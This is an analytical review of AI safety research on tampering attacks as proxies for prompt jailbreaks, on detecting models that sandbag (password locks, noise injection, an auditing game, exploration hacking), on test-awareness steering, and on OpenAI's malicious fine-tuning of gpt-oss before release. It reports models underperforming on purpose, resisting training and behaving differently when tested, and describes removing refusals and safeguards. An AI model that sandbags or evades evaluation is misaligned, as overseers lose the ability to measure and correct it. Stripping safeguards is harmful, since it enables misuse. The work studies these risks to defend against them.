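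The 89% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers analysed the raw gains in accuracy without putting the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large and variable effects dominate the total variance. Suppose the results of all eleven attacks are uncorrelated, and two attacks have a standard deviation of 15 points across models while the other nine have a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is then 2 × 225 + 9 × 9 = 531, and the three largest components account for (225 + 225 + 9) / 531 = 86% of it. The real data may partly resemble this example, because the first component mainly separated the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers from the rest.

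The correlations between pairs of attacks are easier to interpret. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms than prompts do, but that interpretation is hard to reconcile with their reading of the three components.

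### Correlation and conservatism

Tampering results could be useful to the developer of a closed model in two ways. They might correlate with prompt results, so that models fragile under tampering are also fragile under prompts. Or they might be conservative, meaning tampering does at least as much damage as any prompt. Neither property implies the other. If fine-tuning raised every model's accuracy by 40 points and prompts never raised it by more than 15, the fine-tuning results would be a safe upper estimate for prompts but would not show which models were most vulnerable to them.

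In Che and colleagues' experiment, how well a model resisted prompt attacks correlated with how well it resisted embedding perturbation, activation perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning. The team then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Team members working on defences could not see this attack. The correlations were weaker, but the results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with its results. Neither method trains the model on hazardous material, and both may measure how easily a small disturbance removes the safeguard.

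Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the UK institute's attack on 60.

The earlier table suggests that such an estimate may reveal little about how the models rank. Across the seven methods other than TAR, scores after the best prompt attack and after the best tampering attack have a correlation of almost exactly zero. Circuit breaking did better than RMU under prompts and worse under tampering. Seven methods are too few to settle the matter, but a developer choosing between safeguards for a closed model could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at the worst tampering result.

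### How much tampering adds to a forecast

Evaluators will usually have run some prompt attacks already, so Che and colleagues also measured what tampering results add to the results of those attacks. They used linear regression to predict a model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. To simulate evaluating an unfamiliar model, they left all the models from one unlearning method out of each regression, then tested it on those models.

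With four attacks as predictors, the accuracy of the forecast rose from r = 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to r = 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. The paper describes these figures as correlations in its text, but the matching plot shows R², the share of variation that the regression explains. That share rose from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already R².

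Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the predictors. They reported the best combination of four attacks in each case. There are only 5 ways to choose four from five prompt attacks but 330 ways to choose four from eleven attacks of both kinds, so the best combination from the larger set will tend to look better by luck alone.

Che and colleagues believe that the gain is an underestimate because GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective prompt attacks, have a correlation of 0.88, so results from one help predict the other. A new kind of prompt attack might not correlate so closely with any known one, and tampering results would then add more to the prediction. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the experiment does not show which is larger. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, as opposed to the worst.

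### Why 64 of 65 is not a guarantee

All 65 models descend from one model with eight billion weights, and eight versions from a single training run have much in common, so the count is more like eight or nine observations than 65. Even if the estimate had held for all of eight independent models, it could still fail for up to 31% of such models at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05.

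The five prompt attacks are also only stand-ins for the unforeseen attacks that worry developers. Each adds one piece of text to a question, with no further conversation. Che and colleagues ran a harder test on the nine refusal-trained models, which were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight publicly available variants, including one that had been trained to comply with everything. They attacked these models with Cascade, a private method from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's, but tampering did not tend to do more damage than Cascade.

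The fine-tuning runs against these models used at most 64 examples and 16 steps, so a longer attack might have matched Cascade. But a developer who had relied on these short runs would have underestimated what a patient user could achieve. Fine-tuning did more damage than the five simpler prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The damage from fine-tuning did not clearly correlate with the damage from those prompt attacks, but nine models are too few for that to mean much.

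The one exception among the nine was the model that complied with everything. The original Llama model in the unlearning experiment was similar, scoring 0.75 under the best prompt attack and 0.71 under the best tampering attack. Neither model had much of the tested behaviour suppressed, so fine-tuning had little to restore, while a well-chosen prompt could still improve the answers. Evaluators can avoid this underestimate by running both kinds of attack and reporting the higher result.

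The results may not carry over to another test of the same subject, either. The models' scores on the UK institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. After the researchers allowed for this relationship, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio predicted little of the remaining variation in scores on the institute's evaluation. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

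### Evidence from other models

The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without hazardous biology are a counterexample to the assumption that tampering tests are conservative, because putting a paper's abstract in the prompt succeeded where fine-tuning had failed. Whether this matters depends on how hard the missing information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find it for the model, a person could use the same tool without the model.

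In the same experiments, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning longest but were not the most resistant to every kind of prompt. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt began with 16 sample questions and their answers, even though these did not supply the answer to the test question. Filtering did better on average against a universal version of GCG.

The evidence for larger and closed models covers only parts of the argument. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation between prompting and jailbreak-tuning in commercial models, but this compares one jailbreak with another, so it does not show that a model which resists fine-tuning will also resist prompts. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models with 32 and 70 billion weights but ran no prompt attacks on them. The counts of 64 and 60 out of 65 come from one small model from 2024.

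### Do prompts and tampering break the same thing?

A tampering test would be more convincing if prompts and tampering disabled a safeguard in the same way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. The paper reports that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations less similar to the refusal direction, and proposes removing this direction to simulate a worst-case jailbreak.

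However, prompt attacks differ in how they affect a model's internal states. *HARC* (2026) measures activations along two directions, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing. Prompts that gave the model a fictional persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harm direction active. Requests that PAIR had reworded suppressed the harm direction but left the refusal direction active, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. Removing the refusal direction might therefore imitate persona prompts well, but it would imitate PAIR's requests poorly, because they work while that direction is still active.

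Fine-tuning attacks also differ from one another. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One trained the model on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other on ten examples that gave it a new identity. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the original model, the probes worked well from about layer 14 onward. After the attack with harmful answers, their accuracy dropped sharply beyond layer 19, because the attack had disrupted the signal that a request was harmful. After the identity attack, their accuracy stayed almost the same as in the original model. That attack had left the signal in place and changed how the model responded to it.

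Kabir and Tiganj found similar differences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026). They compared training on harmful demonstrations, training with rewards for harmful answers, and removing the refusal direction. All three made the models comply with nearly all harmful requests. Models trained with rewards still recognized that the requests violated safety policy about as reliably as before, while models trained on demonstrations largely lost this ability.

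Kabir and Tiganj also added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering. In Qwen, this cut the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 after reward training, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after training on demonstrations. They present this as a general difference between the two attacks, but their Llama figures do not support that. Llama's score fell from 5.0 to 2.7 after reward training and from 4.9 to 2.5 after training on demonstrations, so reflection helped about equally.

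Neither study compares fine-tuning with prompts, so the evidence against a shared mechanism is indirect. But if two fine-tuning attacks with ten examples each can disable a safeguard in different ways, fine-tuning and an unknown prompt may also disable it in different ways. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list how to choose modifications for estimating worst-case risk as an open problem in the field. One could test this directly by recording one model's activations under many successful prompts and checking which form of tampering changes them most similarly.

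Fine-tuning could give a conservative estimate of the damage prompts can do even if the two work through different mechanisms. It might do more damage just because it is a more powerful way to change behaviour. Without a shared mechanism, though, the estimate is supported only for the kinds of prompt already tested, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for a new kind.

### When a closed model fails only under tampering

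In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about these results, Casper (2025) argued that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model. The first premise is that fine-tuning brings out a harmful capability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger, at least as well as any other method. The second is that the model does not show the capability after fine-tuning. It would follow that no prompt can bring the capability out either.

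The first premise generalizes from experiments, and Cascade and the filtered models are exceptions to it. The second is hard to satisfy. Casper estimated that the best available defenses withstand dozens of fine-tuning examples. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, every method that kept the model useful failed.

A failed tampering test supports a much weaker conclusion. The model with circuit breaking scored 0.66 after tampering, but only 0.28 under the best of five prompt attacks. Some undiscovered prompt might reach 0.66, or the knowledge might still be in the weights but impossible to elicit with any prompt. In the second case, the model is safe to serve as long as users can only send prompts. Murphy and colleagues likewise warn that a company could solve prompt jailbreaks completely and still have a model that is vulnerable to fine-tuning.

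How informative a failure is depends on how often safe models also fail. Suppose 20 of 100 closed models have a dangerous weakness that some prompt can exploit. If fine-tuning breaks all 100, a model that fails still has a 20% chance of having the weakness, the same as before the test. If fine-tuning breaks those 20 and only 40 of the other 80, a model that fails has a 20 in 60 chance of having the weakness, or 33%, and a model that passes does not have it. Current fine-tuning attacks on current models are closer to the first case.

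A developer who treated every failure under tampering as disqualifying would withhold models that are safe behind an interface, or would adopt a defence that ruins them, as TAR nearly did in these tests. A milder attack may be more useful for predicting failures under prompts because only some models fail under it. Results from pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated most consistently with results from prompt attacks, so a model that fails under them is a better candidate for an intensive prompt search than one that fails only after training on hazardous papers.

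## Testing for capabilities that a model conceals

A low score on a test of dangerous skills may mean that the model lacks the skills or that it performed below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could make a model sandbag to avoid regulation, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Unlearning that suppresses knowledge without removing it could accidentally have the same effect. A model might also sandbag on its own if it inferred that a high score would lead to retraining or restrictions.

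An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can fine-tune the model or alter its activations. But if the score stays low, either the attack may have failed or the model may not have the capability. Researchers know of only a few cases in which a model had an ability that ordinary prompting missed, too few to compare attacks. They therefore build models with a hidden capability of known size and measure how much of it each attack recovers.

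### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt. For each problem x, the training data contained two examples:

- x, with an answer from a weak model
- x with the password around it, with an answer from a strong model

The finished model imitates the strong model if it sees the password and the weak one otherwise. Its score with the password shows what it can do, while an ordinary test would give only its score without the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the model without the password and checked how far its score rose toward the password score.

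The researchers hid four skills in models with seven billion weights: programming, competition mathematics, answering MMLU questions, and explaining why a piece of code is wrong. The weak model for most of these tasks had only one billion weights. In programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four.

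Fine-tuning on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its answers are single letters, so each carries at most two bits, and the weak model would have given the same letter about a quarter of the time by chance. A page of working code differs from the weak model's output at many points, so the model learns much more from each example.

Explanations of faulty code were the other exception. A few demonstrations raised the score, but it never came close to the score with the password, probably because the locked model could not imitate the demonstrations well. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained the locked model on answers from the strong model, performance returned almost completely on every task.

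Mediocre demonstrations had a similar effect. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often fell far short of their own hidden ability, regardless of the number of answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an early evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from a previous Claude. If the new model had been hiding a capability, that training might have recovered only part of it.

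Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the other areas, and unlocking also transferred between mathematics and programming. This happened even when each skill had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did not help much. An evaluator may therefore have to train on a skill the model is concealing, without knowing which skills those are.

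Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognize good answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. These methods recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. They did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that could solve very few of the problems. A model locked to produce random tokens did not recover at all. Training on mediocre demonstrations first and then with rewards often worked faster than training with rewards alone.

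### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection needs neither demonstrations nor a password. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add a random number to each weight and run the test again:

W′ = W + ε, where each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The test raises the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeats this sweep with five sets of random numbers. Its result is the improvement ratio, the best score with noise divided by the score without noise.

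An honest model should only get worse, because training has already moved its weights to values that suit the task. If L is the loss on the task, small noise changes it on average by

average of L(W + ε) − L(W) ≈ (σ²/2) · (sum over all weights of the second derivative of L)

Near a minimum of L, none of these second derivatives is negative, so noise cannot lower the average loss. A sandbagging model is not at a minimum of the task's loss, because it has learned or been told to give wrong answers. Noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying skill, in which case the score rises for a while before it collapses.

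Most of the models in the experiment had no lock in their weights. Tice and colleagues simply instructed them to underperform. According to the paper, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark (the results table lists 18, all significant). These are some of the ratios:

| Model and test | Full effort | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
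| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, school science (AI2) | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B with a password lock, GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratios for honest models exceed 1 partly because each is the highest of about 500 noisy measurements. Sandbagging models usually have much higher ratios than honest ones, but an honest Llama model reached 1.14 on one test and a sandbagging one reached only 1.18 on another.

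The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is less impressive than it looks because the model started from such a low score. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so it must have scored below 10% before the noise, while guessing among four options gives about 25%. Noise that only replaced its deliberate errors with guesses would have raised the score at least two and a half times. A score that far below chance is suspicious even without noise, and a model that sandbagged more cautiously would not score so low.

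The Mistral Large experiment is closer to the case that worries evaluators. The model was told to perform as well as possible, but a note among the files it read said that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It answered 66.6% of 30 questions correctly, and some of its written reasoning stated that a wrong answer would protect its deployment. Two versions of the model with added noise answered all 30 correctly, and their reasoning did not mention the note. The noise may have made the model less likely to connect the note with the question. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single case, and that on harder tasks noise might destroy the skill as quickly as it disrupts the sandbagging.

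### The sandbagging game

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested what evaluators can do without that knowledge. One team built five models to mislead evaluators, and two of the models sandbagged on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the other models, with understandable evidence for every accusation.

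In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and train probes on the activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. They did not learn their results in between. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that they gave each model:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
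|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their exact percentages mean little, because they probably exaggerated them to satisfy the rules for winning, but the errors were large. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

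The evaluators could not tell from Cedar's answers that it was concealing its abilities, because its mistakes looked like those of a less capable model. Yew appeared to be much larger than the small reference model available for comparison but was no more capable, so they mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Prompting also misled them, because honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts that had nothing to do with the task.

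The evaluators also trained linear probes on activations from prompts that told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores than the reference model on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues consider them arguably the best method of the first phase. But harmless habits of two other models also triggered the probes, and the evaluators could not correct for this. The probe on Oak did not work, and later analysis showed that its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it.

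Maple's scores came out too high when the researchers compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, but this error disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. With so many possible explanations, the evaluators did not trust the probes enough to accuse Cedar.

Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection only after the game, and its effect was much weaker than in the earlier experiments. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The researchers had typically seen ratios of about 2 for models instructed to sandbag. Noise may disrupt obedience to an instruction more easily than it disrupts behaviour trained into the weights, although Tice and colleagues got large ratios from two password-locked models.

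### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the evaluators chose one question that a model had trouble with and trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a Claude model. They then kept the version of the model that scored highest on the test. This restored Cedar's full performance on multiple tests, and its gains roughly matched the performance it had concealed, so the evaluators correctly changed their verdict.

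They ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. They had rightly suspected Oak, but became less suspicious when training it on reasoning and programming questions did not raise its hacking score. When the researchers later gave Oak one solved hacking challenge, its hacking score rose by 35 percentage points. Evaluators therefore cannot count on the transfer between skills that Greenblatt and colleagues observed. Cedar did show this transfer, gaining 17 points on the hacking challenges after training on one science question, but it sandbagged on nearly everything.

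The same training raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A solved example shows a model how to lay out its reasoning and present an answer, which can help a model that is hiding nothing. Keeping the best of many training stages also biases the measured gain upward. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%.

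The size of a gain from training is also an unreliable measure of how much a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13, so most of the gain from training did not come from undoing the planted password lock.

To measure capability, an evaluator can train every model on a correct demonstration and use the higher score, whether the training ended deliberate underperformance or helped an honest model. Detecting sandbagging requires a threshold that separates these two cases. An evaluator who accused every model that gained 10 points would have wrongly accused Baobab, and one who required a much larger gain could miss a model that was hiding only a little of its ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the task being tested to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there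 was any.

Detecting sandbagging is still useful, because a model that deliberately misleads its developers is a concern even after they have found a particular hidden skill. Removing sandbagging requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research or for tasks beyond human ability. The game also involved only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model, and one team of evaluators, so it does not give a general success rate for any method.

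### Undoing a lock in the activations

Evaluators can also try to switch off a lock without training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared the activations of three small models when they were sandbagging and when they were answering honestly. As with the refusal direction, the difference between the two averages gives a direction v at each layer. Instead of removing the part of each activation h that lies along v, the researchers set it to t, its average value in honest runs:

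h′ = h + (t − h·v)v

They measured success as the share of the gap that the edit closed:

recovery = (accuracy with the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 90% when honest and 83% with the edit, recovery is (83 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 90%. A single edit at one layer restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs where the lock came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%.

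Whether the edit works depends on the layer. In Tan and colleagues' account, early layers write a signal to sandbag along v, and a later layer reads the signal and determines the answer. An edit made too early has no lasting effect because later layers write the signal again, and one made too late doesn't change the answer. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't concealing a capability.

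The edit failed at every layer on locks that had been reinforced with circuit breaking, the defence that reroutes a model's internal representations. Circuit-breaking training changes the whole activation at many layers, not just the part along one direction. Tan and colleagues recovered the locked capabilities by storing the information that the password's tokens pass to later tokens and then supplying it in runs without the password.

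Both methods use information that a real evaluator would lack. The researchers computed v from runs in which the model was already answering honestly, and the stored information came from the password. An evaluator who could make the model answer honestly would have little need to unlock it. The experiments are therefore more useful for explaining how such locks work than for evaluating models, though Tan and colleagues found that the exact content of the password mattered surprisingly little.

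### Steering against test recognition

A model that behaves well in a safety test may do so because it recognizes the test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this recognition significantly more often than earlier models. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so developers also look for signs of recognition in its activations. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, they compute a vector that separates test-like prompts from others, subtract it from the activations and repeat the test.

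Anthropic ran such an experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The company suppressed vectors for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and pretending to be aligned. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model then cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Deception, power-seeking and attempts at self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

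The rise in cooperation suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but side effects of steering could also explain it. Many test prompts are recognizable because they contain a suspicious request. A vector computed from such prompts may partly represent suspicion, and subtracting it would make the model less careful with real misuse too. Comparing the vector with a random one would not separate recognition of a test from suspicion of a request. To separate them, the evaluator would need harmless test prompts and harmful real requests.

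The comparison with older models is more reassuring than the rise itself because steering put only the newer model at a disadvantage. But the comparison shows only how the models differ, so the newer model might still behave unsafely when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

According to the same summary, the model's internal state indicated that it recognized a test in about 29% of audit scenarios. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide, but this is true only if the readings seldom miss such recognition. The two groups of scenarios may also differ in other ways, because an extreme temptation is both easier to recognize as a test and more likely to reveal bad behaviour.

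Making the test less recognizable avoids the side effects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and steering on open-weight models in scenarios that tempt a model to act against its users. Most models almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed system-prompt instructions to reflect on their own thinking.

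Developers also look for sandbagging in their models' everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that monitoring found no instances of it. This is limited evidence, because Cedar's written answers in the sandbagging game did not reveal that it was sandbagging. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

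### Concealment that resists training

Researchers planted nearly all of the locks in these experiments, and a planted lock may be easier to open than concealment that a model develops on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the hidden task before locking them, so the skill may have been easier to recover than it would be in other models. They also built small models for a toy task and found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to open as locks added afterward by fine-tuning. That is still a small number of demonstrations, but the models had only 18 million weights.

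Sandbagging that has been trained into a model can be very fragile. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, a report on a similar contest between two teams, says the researchers had trouble training models to sandbag in a way that survived even weak, unrelated training. They worked with models that sandbagged because of their system prompt. Some of the training restored performance, but it did so by making the models worse at following system prompts in general, so it might not affect a model that sandbagged for its own reasons.

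A capable model might also resist reinforcement learning by deliberately never trying the behaviour that earns a reward. *Exploration Hacking* tested whether this can work by training versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, to underperform on chosen tasks, then using reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost performance.

A model that was only prompted to underperform at writing efficient code returned to normal performance within 100 training steps, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500. On biology questions, a model that picked wrong answers somewhat at random rose from 25% to over 50% accuracy, because it occasionally gave a right answer that training could reinforce. A model that followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question did not improve, because its answers to a given question nearly always earned the same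 reward.

Other versions underperformed only when a prompt looked like a safety evaluation. One passed about 65% of programming tests in ordinary use and about 20% in apparent evaluations, and with a strong enough lock, the lower score stayed flat during training. Another, which had a search tool for biology questions, became more accurate on ordinary prompts during training but less accurate on apparent evaluations, even though training rewarded correct answers in both.

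Training on demonstrations quickly recovered the concealed capabilities. Ten steps of training on correct examples, half of them presented as evaluations, raised the biology model's accuracy on evaluations from 80% to 98%. The programming model recovered within about 100 steps of training on selected answers from a smaller model. Rewarding partly correct answers also made resistance harder. Adding moderate noise to the weights temporarily raised the programming model's score on tasks that looked like evaluations, but only lowered its score on ordinary tasks.

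Existing models show little sign of doing this unprompted, though the results depend on how much they are told about their situation. *Exploration Hacking* found that deliberate resistance was rare when a system prompt said only that the model was in training. With more information and encouragement, accuracy fell by up to about 58 points in Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In another version, 12 models came across the information in files while working on a task. They showed the behaviour in 17.9% of trials with the least information and 23.3% with the most. Many more models reasoned about the training than acted on it. None of these trials tested whether a model could keep resisting during actual training, and newer models may be more consistent.

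*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test for willingness to sandbag when nobody knows what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model ordinary data-analysis questions but claims that they measure its ability to falsify research. The evaluator also tells the model that it has already answered ten correctly, and that models with more than ten correct answers will undergo training that removes this ability and significantly weakens them. A model that doubts the claim or is not motivated to avoid the training should answer as well as it can. Because the questions are harmless, an evaluator can also ask them without the threat and compare the scores. A lower score under the threat would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not which of its earlier test results were too low.

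## Use in release decisions and outside audits

Before OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a version that an attacker has modified.

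### The fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6 million at three dollars an hour. An attacker at the top of the assumed budget could therefore pay for such a run, and would be limited mainly by a lack of skill and data.

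To remove refusals, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version trained on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw or break a code to find a hidden string.

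The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open-weight models of mid-2025: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, and they got past the three open-weight models' refusals with jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling. They did not fine-tune those three models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did in biology.

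| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Significantly above all three |
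| SecureBio's tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The model card covers the final version of gpt-oss, while the paper used a slightly earlier one. In the model card, o3 also leads on tacit knowledge.

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above the experts' roughly 20%. On ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in lab protocols, gpt-oss scored below the median expert's 42% even after extra training on this skill, as did every other model tested.

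Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned version did not try the browser in 74% of its attempts. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts it three percentage points below o3's. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on promising approaches too soon. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions did not help either, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning failed only because the model produced too few good attempts to reward. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

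### How the results supported release

OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what people could do with open-weight models in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

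That conclusion is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Let C(m) be the greatest harmful capability that an attacker can get out of model m. The release then adds

C(new model) − the highest C(m) among existing open-weight models

The difference can be zero even if every model involved is very dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the new model, gpt-oss, but not its rivals, so they underestimated what the rivals could do, as they acknowledge. This error favours caution because it overstates how much gpt-oss adds to existing capabilities. For example, if the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and an unmodified rival scores 57, the measured difference is 3 points. But if fine-tuning would raise the rival's score to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing.

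However, they probably underestimated gpt-oss too. Their training data were small and incomplete, their agents used simple tools, and they did not train the model on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. If better methods would raise gpt-oss's score to 68, the model would add 6 points after all. The published tests do not show which error is larger. Both errors make the absolute danger look smaller than it is.

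The claim that gpt-oss stayed below High also depends on a threshold that OpenAI has not published. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The claim therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which is about errors in lab protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds internally, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them.

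The conclusion may also become less reliable over time. OpenAI can't recall the model, and people can combine it with tools, data and training methods that did not exist in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws. It becomes feasible for more people as computing gets cheaper. METR's review left out attackers who start from someone else's improvements. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model at great expense for legitimate research and publish the new weights.

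Comparing each release with existing models also lets the accepted level of risk creep upward. Suppose developers may release any model that scores at most 4 points above the best open one. After ten releases, the best open model could score 40 points higher without anyone having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. The baseline rose even during their study. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the leading open model, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were competitive with it, came out before OpenAI had finished its tests.

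### How far the frontier has moved

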